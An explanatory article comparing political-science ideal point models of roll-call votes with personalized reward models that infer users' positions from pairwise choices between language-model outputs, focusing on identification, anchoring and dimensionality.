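# Ideal point models and the problem of locating individual users in a learned value space

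## How a position is inferred from yes-or-no choices

An ideal point model is a statistical model that uses people's choices to estimate their positions in a space of options. A person's ideal point is the position they most prefer. Analysts cannot observe it directly, so they infer it from responses to items such as votes in a legislature, survey questions, or pairs of texts from which a reader picks the better one. Political scientists built the modern versions to study the US Congress using roll calls, which record each legislator's yea or nay. *Ideal Point Estimation* (Carroll, 2023), an annotated bibliography of the field, traces the idea to spatial theories of politics and to psychometrics (the statistics of mental testing), and lists later applications to courts, opinion surveys, campaign donations and the accounts people follow on Twitter.

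Developers of AI systems now face a similar task. They show people two outputs of a language model, ask which is better, and in some recent work use a few of these answers to infer what a particular user values. The two problems share much of their mathematics, and political scientists have had far longer to find out where the inference goes wrong. Their experience may not carry over to users, however, because the data differ in important ways.

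### The spatial model of voting

Everson, Valelly and Wiseman, in *NOMINATE and American Political History*, a primer for readers without mathematical training, imagine a moderately hawkish legislator whose preferred defense budget is $300 billion. This legislator would like a budget of $250 billion less and $200 billion less still, and would think $400 billion foolish and $500 billion more so. If the choice were between $299 billion and $301 billion, the legislator might vote either way. A vote between $300 billion and $200 billion is far more predictable, but still not certain. The legislator might vote for the lower figure because a dovish niece has promised dinner and the opera in return, and the higher one will pass anyway. Spatial modelers call such a vote an error, although the legislator had a reason for it that the model leaves out.

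Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, gave this picture what has become its standard mathematical form, and Seo, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation*, set out the one-dimensional version much as it appears here. Put every option on a single line, and let x be a legislator's ideal point. On a given roll call, a yea supports an outcome at position z and a nay supports an outcome at position p, usually the status quo. The legislator's utility, meaning how much the legislator likes an outcome, falls with the square of the distance:

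utility of yea = −(x − z)² + a random shock

utility of nay = −(x − p)² + another random shock

The shocks stand for everything outside the model, the niece included. The legislator votes yea if the first quantity comes out larger than the second. Leaving the shocks aside, the advantage of yea over nay is

−(x − z)² + (x − p)² = 2(z − p)x + (p² − z²).

Multiplying out the squares gives −x² from the first term and +x² from the second. These cancel, leaving a linear function of x.

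As for the shocks, Clinton and colleagues assume that the difference between them follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, centered on zero and with standard deviation s (roughly, its typical size). Dividing by s then gives the probability of a yea:

P(yea) = Φ(a + bx), with a = (p² − z²)/s and b = 2(z − p)/s.

Here Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. It is 0.5 at t = 0, about 0.84 at t = 1 and about 0.98 at t = 2.

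In a roll call with yea at 1, nay at 0 and s = 2, a = (0 − 1)/2 = −0.5 and b = 2(1 − 0)/2 = 1. For a legislator at 0.5, a + bx is zero, so the probability of a yea is one half. A legislator at 0 votes yea with probability 0.31 and a legislator at 1 with probability 0.69. The position at which yea and nay are equally likely is the item's cutpoint. *To Simulate or NOMINATE?* (Clinton and Jackman, 2009) points out that the cutpoint is the midpoint between the yea and nay positions, whatever the size of the shocks. The item's discrimination, b, measures how sharply the probability of a choice changes with a person's position. Reducing s from 2 to 1 leaves the cutpoint at 0.5 but doubles b, so the legislator at 1 now votes yea with probability 0.84.

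An item's response function is the curve that gives the probability of a yea at each position. In this model it is monotone, meaning it only rises or only falls from one end of the line to the other, because x² cancels, leaving a + bx, which moves in one direction along the line, and Φ always increases. With s = 2, a legislator at 3 votes for the proposal at 1 with probability 0.99, while a legislator whose ideal point is the proposal itself does so with probability only 0.69. This is because the squared distance to the status quo exceeds the squared distance to the proposal by 5 (9 − 4) for the legislator at 3, but by only 1 (1 − 0) for the legislator at 1. The model therefore cannot represent someone at 3 who regularly votes nay because the proposal does not go far enough, which would require a response function with a peak in the middle.

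### From votes back to positions

The formula predicts votes from positions, so estimating positions from votes means working backward. Estimation uses the likelihood, the probability that a given set of positions would have produced the votes legislators actually cast. Everson and colleagues explain it with a slot machine that pays out on 10 of 100 plays. If the machine pays with probability q on each play, the probability of that exact sequence of wins and losses is q¹⁰(1 − q)⁹⁰. This is largest at q = 0.1, so 0.1 is the best estimate.

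A legislator's position can be estimated the same way. Suppose three roll calls have cutpoints at −1, 0 and 1, each with b = 1, and a legislator votes yea, yea and nay. The probability of that record is 0.08 for someone at −1, 0.35 at 0, 0.45 at 0.6 and 0.15 at 2. It peaks near 0.6. If the legislator instead votes yea all three times, the probability of the record keeps rising the farther right the legislator sits, so no finite position is best. Clinton and Jackman describe the same problem in real legislatures, both for members with extreme voting histories and for very lopsided votes.

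In practice the analyst does not know the roll-call parameters either. With one dimension, n legislators and m roll calls, there are n ideal points and 2m roll-call parameters to estimate. For the 105th Senate, with 100 members and 534 non-unanimous roll calls, that makes 1,168 numbers. Clinton and colleagues use an algorithm that starts from arbitrary values and alternates between estimating the ideal points given the roll-call parameters and estimating the parameters given the ideal points. Each step amounts to ordinary regression. Educational testers had long used an equivalent model, with a pupil's ability in place of the ideal point and a test question in place of the roll call.

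This inference assumes that, given the legislators' positions, their shocks are independent of one another. Party whips violate this assumption by pushing many members the same way at once. Clinton and colleagues warn that the estimated positions then look more polarized than the true ones. The line's zero, unit and direction are conventions, which analysts may set by placing Senator Kennedy at −1 and Senator Helms at +1.

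### NOMINATE and the Bayesian model

The best-known scores for members of Congress come from an older method, NOMINATE. It dates from 1982–83, according to Voteview, the website that carries the scores, and Poole and Rosenthal (1985), in *A Spatial Model for Legislative Roll Call Analysis*, presented it to political scientists. It too places legislators and roll calls in one space by maximizing a likelihood. The chief difference lies in the shape of the utility. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers use a quadratic, which drops ever more steeply with distance. NOMINATE uses a Gaussian, a bell-shaped curve that is steep at middling distances and almost flat far away. In the version that Poole, Lewis and colleagues (2011) describe in *Scaling Roll Call Votes with wnominate in R*, the utility of an outcome at distance d on one dimension is

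β exp(−w²d²/2),

where β sets the weight of position relative to the random shocks and w sets how quickly utility falls away.

For a legislator very far from both outcomes, the difference in utility between them is very large under the quadratic curve and close to zero under the Gaussian. Near the ideal point, the two curves have almost the same shape. Clinton and Jackman say this is why the two methods usually produce nearly identical positions, and why any differences are typically at the extremes. They add that NOMINATE's curve and scaling parameters help reduce the influence of votes that look out of character. NOMINATE's shocks also follow a slightly different distribution, but Luque and Sosa (2022) note in *Operationalizing Legislative Bodies* that in one dimension the two kinds of shock lead to similar results on different scales.

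The methods also differ in how they handle legislators and votes that provide little information. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers use a Bayesian approach, which starts with a prior distribution describing how plausible each position is before any votes are seen. They combine this prior with the votes to get a range of probable positions for each legislator. The prior keeps the estimated position finite even for a legislator who always votes yea. NOMINATE instead restricts positions to between −1 and 1. By default, it also drops legislators who vote fewer than 20 times and roll calls on which the losing side has under 2.5 percent of the vote.

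Clinton and colleagues compared NOMINATE with their own Bayesian model on the 106th House. NOMINATE used 871 roll calls, while the Bayesian model used all 1,073 that were not unanimous, a total of 444,326 individual votes. The two models' positions correlated at 0.996, and the one-dimensional Bayesian model classified 89.9 percent of the votes correctly. Because it kept more of the lopsided votes, it also distinguished between Democrats on the far left whom NOMINATE placed close together. Agreement this close depends on having many legislators, many shared roll calls and one dominant dimension. In *A Brief Primer on Ideal Point Estimates*, Clinton (2008) says that all the methods give the same answer, but only in one dimension and for "well-behaved" legislatures.

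### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry model

A reward model scores the outputs of an AI system by how much people are likely to prefer them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and choose the better one. Developers train the reward model on these choices, then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behavior.

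The link between scores and choices is nearly always the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, and senators are placed by the same principle of likelihood.

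This formula has no x. Each response has one score, which all annotators share. As Halpern and colleagues put it, this approach treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy observations of a common truth. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) states the assumption behind this reading, which is that annotators are drawn at random from the population and their biases follow a logistic distribution. The shock therefore includes what a spatial model would attribute to a person's position.

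Suppose 60 of 100 annotators always prefer a blunt answer and 40 always prefer a gentle one. A single reward model fitted to their choices would score the blunt answer higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The gap would be the same if all 100 annotators were identical and each chose the blunt answer 60 percent of the time. The model's scores therefore don't show whether annotators disagree with each other or are each undecided, and in both cases training pushes the language model toward bluntness for everybody.

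In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that, given unlimited data and complete freedom in setting the scores, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses by Borda count, an old voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of beating the other candidates. Suppose 55 percent of annotators rank three answers A, C, B and the other 45 percent rank them C, B, A. Answer A beats each rival 55 percent of the time. Answer C beats A 45 percent of the time but always beats B, for an average of 72.5 percent, so C receives the highest score even though a majority prefers A. Halpern and colleagues note that broadly acceptable answers generally score higher under this rule than divisive ones, and critics have long complained that it favors the bland.

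A compromise between users' preferences can still harm some of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Their feedback trains the assistant to mention the grant less. The majority gains slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to see how they could afford college.

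Anonymous comparisons do not contain information about how much each side cares. Suppose 60 percent of users prefer A by 5 points of reward and 40 percent prefer B by 10. B is then better by 1 point on average. But users in both groups almost always choose the option they prefer, so A still wins about 60 percent of comparisons, just as it would if the two groups cared equally. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that, in general, nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous preferences.

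Researchers have therefore begun to include the person in the formula again. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) keeps the Bradley-Terry equation but gives each type of person a separate reward function, which a model must infer from a few of that person's choices. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) discusses several related methods, including one that learns a list of numbers for each user and another that compresses a user's past comparisons into a hidden variable. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) returns to the ideal point, representing users and outputs as points in one learned space.

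### Legislators and users

Let a learned map f turn each output into a point in a value space, a space that developers learn from many users' choices and in which each user has a position. That position, a list of numbers v, is the user vector. If a user's reward for an output falls with the squared distance between f(output) and v, the lead of output A over output B is

2(f(A) − f(B))·v + |f(B)|² − |f(A)|²,

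where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up, and the bars denote distance from the origin. This is the roll call equation again, apart from the scale of the shocks, with v in the place of x and several dimensions instead of one. The square of v has canceled just as x² did. Other personalized reward models drop the distances and treat v as a set of weights on features of the output. The lead is then (f(A) − f(B))·v, which is also a straight line in the user's numbers.

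| In a legislature | In a personalized reward model |
|---|---|
| Legislator | User |
| Roll call | A prompt and a pair of outputs |
| Yea and nay positions | Positions of the two outputs in the value space |
| Yea or nay | The output the user picks |
| Ideal point | User vector |

Legislators and chatbot users supply very different data. A member of the House votes on about 600 roll calls in a session, according to Everson and colleagues, and the other 434 members face the same ones. A chatbot user may give only a few answers, so one odd choice affects the estimated position much more, and the estimate has to rely on what other users are like.

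Users also rarely judge the same pair of outputs. When hundreds of legislators vote on one bill, an analyst can estimate the bill's a and b from their votes without reading it. A pair seen by only one user yields a single yes or no, which is too little to estimate its a and b. Halpern and colleagues stress that comparisons are sparse, since a small subset of evaluators covers a tiny part of a practically unlimited set of responses.

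Reward models avoid this difficulty because their items are text. The map f, usually a neural network, computes an output's position from its words, so it can place an output that no user has judged. Roll call models can't do this for a new bill, which has no a or b until somebody votes on it. Clinton and Jackman note that neither NOMINATE nor their own model can predict votes outside the sample. But in a reward model, every user's position depends on the same map. If f gives two outputs the same position although they differ in a quality that one user cares about, that user's choices between them have no effect on the user vector, no matter how many the user makes.

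## What the choices leave undetermined

A map with several dimensions needs more conventions than a single line does, and some of them affect what people read off the map, such as which of two members is closer to a third. Statisticians call this the identification problem. A model is identified if the data could in principle single out one set of parameter values. If it is not identified, collecting more votes does not help, because the competing sets of values predict every vote equally well.

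### The coordinate system of a voting model

In d dimensions, a legislator's ideal point x and a roll call's discrimination b are each a list of d numbers. The probability of a yea is Φ(a + b·x).

The one-dimensional roll call with yea at 1, nay at 0 and s = 2 has a = −0.5 and b = 1, so a + bx is 0.5 for a legislator at 1. Adding 10 to the positions of the legislator and both outcomes changes a to −10.5 and leaves b at 1. The legislator is now at 11, and a + bx is still 0.5. If every position is doubled instead, the legislator moves to 2, and halving b keeps the sum at 0.5. Reversing the line moves the legislator to −1 and changes b to −1, which also gives 0.5. Clinton and colleagues compare this to the difficulty of stating a belief about tomorrow's temperature in degrees before agreeing on Fahrenheit or centigrade.

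With two dimensions, one can also rotate the whole map. Luque and Sosa show in a single line that turning ideal points and discriminations by the same angle leaves b·x unchanged. The freedom is wider than that, however. Let M be any d-by-d matrix that has an inverse, and let c be any list of d numbers. Replace every ideal point x by Mx + c, every b by b′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀb, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns, and every a by a′ = a − b′·c. Then

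a′ + b′·(Mx + c) = a − b′·c + b·x + b′·c = a + b·x,

so every predicted vote stays as it was.

M can rotate or reflect the map. It can also stretch one axis more than another, or slant the map so that squares become parallelograms. Stretching and slanting change which legislators are close together. A model built on distance allows this because votes do not fix where the outcomes lie. In the example above, yea at 2, nay at −1 and s = 6 give the same a and b as yea at 1, nay at 0 and s = 2, so votes cannot distinguish a large change that legislators judge erratically from a small one that they judge carefully. *Euclidean Ideal Point Estimation From Roll-Call Data via Distance-Based Bipartite Network Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that entirely different bill locations can generate identical item parameters. After any slanting of the map, new outcome positions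 exist that fit the new a and b.

In their own model, the log-odds of a yea fall linearly with the straight-line distance between legislator and bill, so slanting the map would change the predictions. Shifting, rotating or reflecting the whole map would not, nor would rescaling it equally in all directions if the model's coefficient on distance is adjusted to compensate.

In the standard model, an analyst must supply one convention for each free number. The shift c has d entries and the matrix M has d², so the total is d + d² = d(d + 1). That is two in one dimension (the zero and the unit), six in two dimensions and twelve in three. Clinton and colleagues credit the identification conditions to a 2003 paper by their coauthor Rivers. A two-dimensional model of the 105th Senate has 1,802 parameters, and every distance on its map depends on the six conventions.

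### How analysts fix the coordinates

One remedy is to fix the positions of d + 1 legislators. In two dimensions, three legislators with two coordinates each supply the six numbers, provided the three do not lie on one line. The values are arbitrary, but the choice of legislators determines what the axes mean. If an analyst places a senator at the top of the second axis to mark one end of a dispute over civil rights, the axis measures civil rights only to the extent that this senator differs from the other two on that issue. Luque and Sosa therefore recommend anchor legislators with known and distinctive voting patterns. Fixing the anchors also removes their margins of error and transfers any uncertainty about their relative positions to everyone else's positions.

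Another option is to standardize the ideal points to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. In one dimension this supplies the two restrictions, but the mirror image still fits equally well. Clinton and colleagues call this local identification, because no nearby set of values fits as well. In two dimensions, standardizing both axes and requiring them to be uncorrelated imposes only five restrictions, so the angle of rotation is still free. Standardizing also makes the unit depend on who is in the chamber. If every senator moved twice as far from the center, the standardized positions would not change, and the model would instead estimate higher discrimination for the roll calls.

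Reflection needs a separate remedy. *Practical Issues in Implementing and Understanding Bayesian Ideal Point Estimation* (Bafumi, Gelman and colleagues, 2005) develops one using the votes of 29 Supreme Court justices between 1954 and 2000. Reversing the sign of every parameter gives a second solution as good as the original, and a Bayesian estimate that averages over both puts every justice at exactly 0. Designers of ability tests avoid this problem because they know which answers are correct, but in politics someone has to specify which end of the scale is liberal.

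Coders had already labeled each justice's vote as liberal or conservative, so an analyst could require every case to have positive discrimination. Bafumi and colleagues preferred to estimate the sign for each case, because the labels contain mistakes. Fewer than 5 percent of cases had negative estimates, which they attributed to miscoding or to coalitions that cut across the usual liberal-conservative divide.

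Restricting one justice's position is enough to settle which way the line runs, for example by placing the very liberal William Douglas below zero or the very conservative Antonin Scalia above it. Sandra Day O'Connor, a centrist, would be a bad choice because her position and its mirror image are both near zero, so requiring hers to be positive would barely settle the direction. In the end they required justices appointed by Republican presidents to sit to the right of Democratic appointees on average. The estimated gap was 0.4 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from 0.1 to 0.7. They also used that interval to test the restriction, since estimates piled up against zero would have meant that it was cutting off solutions at an arbitrary point.

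Models that also let a legislator's position shift on particular votes need further restrictions.

### Votes without an assumed utility curve

So far, the utility curve has been quadratic. In *Roll Call Data and Ideal Points*, Kalandrakis (2006) asked what votes reveal without that assumption. The only remaining assumption is that each legislator's utility is strictly concave, meaning it has a single peak and falls more and more steeply away from it. It may fall faster on one side than on the other.

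Assuming symmetric utility can put an ideal point in the wrong place. The legislator whose ideal defense budget is $300 billion might regard a shortfall as dangerous and a surplus as merely wasteful, and so choose $400 billion over $250 billion. An analyst who assumes symmetric utility and ignores random shocks would have to conclude that the ideal budget is above $325 billion, the midpoint of the two options.

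Kalandrakis proved that if legislators' preferences can be asymmetric around their ideal points, any voting record, however long, is consistent with any assignment of ideal points. Even in one dimension, there are always yea and nay positions, the same for all legislators, and strictly concave utilities with the assigned ideal points that reproduce every vote without random shocks. The votes therefore carry no information about the ideal points if the positions of the outcomes are unknown.

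To see why, suppose every yea outcome lies to the left of all the legislators and every nay outcome to the right, with each roll call's pair outside the previous one. A legislator's utility curve can then be drawn outward from the ideal point, dropping more steeply at each new pair on the side the legislator voted against. The earlier parts of the curve don't prevent this, because each new pair lies farther out. This works for any sequence of votes, and therefore for every legislator. As long as ideal points differ, Kalandrakis's own construction keeps at least one outcome of each pair within the range of the legislators' ideal points, so the theorem does not depend on proposals that nobody wants.

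The paper applies this to the 675 roll calls of the 108th Senate. NOMINATE plausibly orders six of the senators from left to right. Kalandrakis then moves the most extreme Democrat and the most extreme Republican together to the far left, and the two most moderate senators to the far right. By the theorem, this arrangement can also account for all 675 votes perfectly.

Standard models still return estimates because they assume that utility is symmetric, falling equally fast on both sides of a legislator's ideal point. A roll call's cutpoint is then the same for everyone, so each vote is evidence about which side of it a legislator is on, and votes across many roll calls put the legislators in order. Without symmetry, each legislator may have a different cutpoint on each roll call. Kalandrakis accepts that the parametric models are statistically identified, but objects that the identification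 comes from their assumptions about utility and its random part.

The theorem shows that scrambled ideal points could fit an orderly voting record, but not that this is likely. They fit only if the legislators' preferences are lopsided in just the right ways. A reader may fairly dismiss such preferences as contrived, but that is a judgment about utilities that doesn't come from the votes. Kalandrakis also allows that the scores can summarize voting patterns. Senator Sarbanes does vote more like Senator Schumer than like Senator Nelson of Florida, but the votes alone can't establish whether this is because Sarbanes and Schumer are more liberal than Nelson.

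Knowing the positions of the outcomes restores some information. On a line, the outcome a legislator rejects cannot lie between the legislator's ideal point and the outcome they accept. The vote for $400 billion over $250 billion therefore rules out an ideal budget of $250 billion or less. This conclusion is weaker than "above $325 billion", but it holds for a curve of any shape, symmetric or not. In votes on the minimum wage, the positions are dollar amounts. Where no natural scale exists, Kalandrakis suggests using expert surveys or analysis of the bills' text. But *Rationalizable voting* (Kalandrakis, 2010) shows that in a space of two or more dimensions, knowing only that the same alternative appears in two votes places no joint restriction on ideal points.

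Even the full text of a language model's output does not show where the output lies in a value space, so the map f has to learn that position from the same choices that locate the users. Because f must give similar texts similar positions, it has less freedom than a model that can put each bill anywhere, and the theorem does not carry over directly. It still seems safe to infer that a user's estimated position depends on the assumed form of the reward as well as on the user's answers.

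### The same freedom in a learned value space

Some reward models treat the user vector v as weights on d learned features of an output A, written f(A), and compute the reward as v·f(A). *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) and *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* both use this form, as does LoRe, a low-rank method for new users who have given few answers.

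Here too, replacing f by Mf and v by (M⁻¹)ᵀv leaves every user's reward for every output unchanged, which gives d² free numbers. Some models add a reward g(A) that all users share. If g can take any form, adding a constant vector c to every user vector and subtracting c·f(A) from g(A) also changes nothing. This adds d free numbers, for a total of d(d + 1), the same as for roll calls. The shared reward has the same role as a in the roll-call model. In a model without a shared reward, the zero vector has a meaning because a user with that vector is equally likely to choose either output in any pair.

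The rewards are also undetermined in a way that doesn't affect the user vectors. Users usually compare responses to one prompt at a time, so raising the score of every response to that prompt by the same amount doesn't change any comparison. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that scores are therefore comparable only between items or features connected by similar training comparisons. If annotators only compare poems with poems and code with code, the data don't determine whether a given poem should outscore a given program.

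A small example shows what happens to users. Suppose a model has two features, warmth and detail. User 1 cares only about warmth, user 2 only about detail, and user 3 likes warmth and dislikes detail. Output A leads output B by 2 in warmth and by 1 in detail. Now keep warmth as the first feature, and let the second be detail minus warmth, so that A's lead over B becomes (2, −1). The user vectors change to match:

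| User | Original vector | New vector | Lead of A over B, both versions | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.88 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.73 |
| 3 | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | 1 | 0.73 |

The matrix that turns the old vectors into the new ones has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The two models make the same predictions about every user's choice between any two outputs, but the distances between users differ. User 1 is 1.41 from user 2 and 1 from user 3 in the original model, and these distances become 1 and 1.41 in the new one. A developer who looked up the user most similar to user 1 would therefore get user 3 from the original model and user 2 from the new one.

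The choices don't determine what the axes mean either. User 2 gives warmth a weight of 0 in one version and 1 in the other, although the warmth feature is the same in both. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* suggests that each learned feature can be read as a criterion people use to express their preferences, but that is one reading among many unless something outside the comparisons fixes the axes. Developers often add a penalty on the squared size of the learned numbers, which narrows the possibilities but doesn't rule out rotations, because they leave that size unchanged.

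Any such change leaves predicted choices and held-out accuracy the same, so predictive tests cannot show which version is right. It also preserves comparisons built from predictions, such as how often two users would pick different outputs from a fixed set of pairs, and a few geometric facts, such as whether one user is exactly midway between two others. Raw distances are not preserved, but developers can first rescale the space so that the user vectors have a standard deviation of one on every axis and no correlation between axes. Distances in the rescaled space are the same in every version, though they depend on which users the developers included.

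This becomes a practical problem when a model is retrained. Two runs on the same data can settle on different versions, and a vector saved from one is then meaningless in the other. If the developer in the example kept user 2's old vector (0, 1) after retraining produced the new features, A's lead over B would be −1, and the model would predict B with probability 0.73. Political scientists have the same problem. Lee and colleagues ran their estimation five times on votes from the 118th House and note that coordinates are not directly comparable across the runs. Within a run, they align the successive draws by shifting, rotating and reflecting each one to match a reference. In a model of the form v·f, these movements would not always be enough, because the versions may also differ by a stretch or a slant.

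Some designs fix the axes beforehand. *FaST* (2025) gives each feature its own reward model, freezes those models, and learns only a user's weights on them from a questionnaire. With the features fixed, no matrix can be inserted between the user and feature factors, so weights from different users refer to the same features. However, the features must be right from the start. The questionnaire must also separate them, because if the warmer answer is always the more detailed one, a user's choices can't show how much weight belongs to warmth and how much to detail.

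Reflection also has a counterpart. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) considers several experts who compare behaviors, each with an unknown degree of trustworthiness. This degree is negative for an expert who systematically prefers the worse option. Only the product of trustworthiness and reward difference affects the choices, so the data determine the reward only up to a shift and multiplication by any nonzero number, including a negative one. Honest experts judging by one reward and contrary experts judging by its opposite produce identical records. As with the Supreme Court, determining the direction of the scale requires outside knowledge.

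### Anchors for reward means and variances

A related problem affects models that represent disagreement without giving each user a vector. Such a model can treat the reward of a response as varying across annotators, with an average and a spread. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) also allows the rewards of different responses to be correlated, and proves that infinitely many combinations of averages and covariances give the same pairwise choice probabilities. With three responses, for example, there are only three pairwise probabilities, but describing the averages and covariances takes four numbers even after the zero and unit of the reward scale are fixed.

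Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study the simpler case without correlations. Each response has an average reward r and a standard deviation s, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)).

Adding a constant to every r leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, and so does multiplying every r and s by the same positive number. For example, if the average gap between two responses is 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the response with the higher r is chosen with probability 0.76, and the probability is the same if the gap and both standard deviations are 10. The comparisons therefore can't show how large the disagreement about a response is in absolute terms.

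Their remedy is to add judgments of single responses. Fix two thresholds, t₁ and t₂, which divide bad responses from normal ones and normal from good. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that a response's reward exceeds each threshold, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the standard bell curve that have those shares below them. Then

s = (t₂ − t₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + s·z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If a response exceeds 0 with probability 0.84 and 1 with probability 0.50, then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so r and s are both 1. If the first probability is 0.69 instead, z₁ is 0.5, so r is still 1 but s is 2. A single threshold would give only one equation for the two unknowns, r and s. The two thresholds set the zero and unit of the reward scale, just as fixing the positions of two legislators sets the zero and unit of a line.

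In simulations, the anchored model recovered both the averages and the spreads. On real data, where the true spread is unknown, Fang and colleagues had to judge the estimates indirectly. Without anchors, the estimated average and spread were strongly correlated across responses, and anchors weakened the correlation. Anchors also usually raised accuracy. Trained on MultiPref, a dataset in which several annotators judge each pair, a model without anchors scored 73.2 percent on the benchmark RewardBench, while the anchored versions scored between 78.4 and 82.1 percent. With half the anchor labels, the method kept most of its advantage. On a second benchmark, however, two of the three anchored versions trained on MultiPref scored 56.3 and 58.2 percent, below the 59.3 percent of a plain Bradley-Terry model.

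The gains in accuracy are also hard to attribute to identification alone. The anchored versions learned from anchor labels produced by an existing reward model or by language models acting as judges, and the other versions did not have these quality judgments.

These anchors set the scale of a reward that all users share, but they do not locate any individual. For user vectors in d dimensions, the count of d(d + 1) constraints suggests using d + 1 reference users as anchors instead, with developers holding their vectors fixed each time they retrain. These users' tastes would have to stay the same between runs and, as with anchor legislators, differ in every direction the space is supposed to measure.

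## How many dimensions: the Senate and the public compared

The number of conventions and anchors a model needs depends on d, its number of dimensions, which the researcher has to choose. Adding a dimension nearly always improves a model's fit to the choices used to estimate it, so fit alone is a poor guide. In *The Structure of Political Choices*, Marble and Tyler (2021) looked for the number of dimensions that best predicted answers not used to estimate the model. They found that one dimension was enough for both US senators and the American public, but predicted senators' votes much better than the public's opinions.

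### Dimensionality and constraint

Ordinary voters' opinions fit a left-right scale less neatly than politicians' votes do. Some political scientists have concluded that a map of the public needs more dimensions, perhaps one for economic issues and another for moral ones. Marble and Tyler object that this confuses dimensionality, the number of shared axes needed to describe differences between people, with constraint, which is how well a person's position on those axes predicts their choices.

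Their example is a voter who is conservative on government spending but favors generous unemployment benefits, perhaps after having been unemployed. If this view is stable, it is an idiosyncratic preference, meaning a real preference that the shared axes do not predict. When many voters have exceptions like this, each on a different issue and for a different reason, constraint is low. Adding another axis would not help predict these exceptions, because an axis records a pattern that many people share. An analyst who sees only these voters' scores may mistake them for centrists.

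Any level of constraint can occur with any number of dimensions. In two imaginary towns, residents answer yes-or-no questions that each divide the town evenly. People in Easton differ on two unrelated axes, economic and moral, and their positions on each follow a standard bell curve. Half the questions concern only economics and half only morals, and each has a discrimination of 2 on its own axis. Someone who knew only residents' economic positions could predict 85 percent of the economic answers and 50 percent of the moral ones, or about 68 percent overall. Weston has only one axis, and every question has a discrimination of 0.62, so knowing residents' positions also predicts about 68 percent of their answers. A one-axis model therefore performs equally well in both towns, but adding the moral axis would raise accuracy to 85 percent in Easton, and there is no second axis to add in Weston.

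Measuring constraint requires a baseline. Marble and Tyler use a model with no positions, which predicts the same thing for everyone on a given item. If ideal points follow a standard bell curve on each axis, the chance that a randomly chosen person says yea is

Φ(a / √(1 + |b|²)),

where |b| is the length of the list of discriminations. For the roll call with a = −0.5 and b = 1, this is 0.36, so the baseline predicts a nay from everybody. Once the positions are known, the probability of a yea becomes 0.93 for a legislator at 2 and 0.07 for one at −1. If b were only 0.1 and the overall chance were still 0.36, the two probabilities would be 0.44 and 0.32. The model would again predict a nay from both legislators, and knowing their positions would gain nothing.

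### Hiding one answer at a time

The main comparison is between the 109th Senate (2005–2007), with 102 members and 645 roll calls, and the 2012 American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey of the public with 2,054 respondents. The data from the survey cover 28 questions on subjects such as health insurance, immigration and defense spending. When a question had more than two possible answers, Marble and Tyler reduced them to two by splitting at the average.

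Each dataset is a table with a row for every person and a column for every item. Marble and Tyler hid a random 10 percent of the cells and fitted models with 0 to 25 dimensions to the remaining cells. They used each model to predict the hidden answers, counting a prediction as correct if the model gave the actual answer a probability above one half. Held-out accuracy is the share of correct predictions.

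Only single cells are hidden because the model needs some answers from every person and on every item. It estimates each person's position from that person's own answers, so someone whose whole row is hidden has no estimated position beyond the population average. Each item also has its own a and b, which the model estimates from the answers in that item's column. With only single cells hidden, the model still has about 550 votes from a typical senator and about 23 answers from a typical ANES respondent. Developers of reward models that place outputs by their text can hide whole columns, but they still have no answers from which to estimate a new user's position.

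The test is needed because extra dimensions let a model fit chance patterns more easily. At 25 dimensions, the model estimates 25 coordinates for an ANES respondent from about 23 visible answers. Some of those answers will go together by chance, and a dimension fitted to that pattern predicts the visible answers well but the hidden ones badly. The Bayesian prior reduces this overfitting but does not prevent it.

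Marble and Tyler also checked that the method can find extra dimensions when they exist. Their *Online Appendix* (2020) describes simulated datasets with 0 to 5 true dimensions, some the size of the Senate data and others with 1,000 people and 20 questions. Held-out accuracy was always highest at the true number of dimensions. However, the conditions were favorable because every axis had a discrimination of 1 or −1 on every item, and so affected every choice. The simulations do not show that the method would find an axis that matters on only a few items.

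### What the hidden answers showed

In the ANES, held-out accuracy fell when the model had more than one dimension. In the Senate, it fell only beyond three, but the small gains from the second and third dimensions were not statistically significant. Marble and Tyler therefore treat one dimension as the most reasonable choice for both groups. They report that models with too many dimensions can do worse than a baseline that uses no positions. They reached the same conclusions when they scored models by the probability given to each hidden answer, which distinguishes a confident correct prediction from a lucky one.

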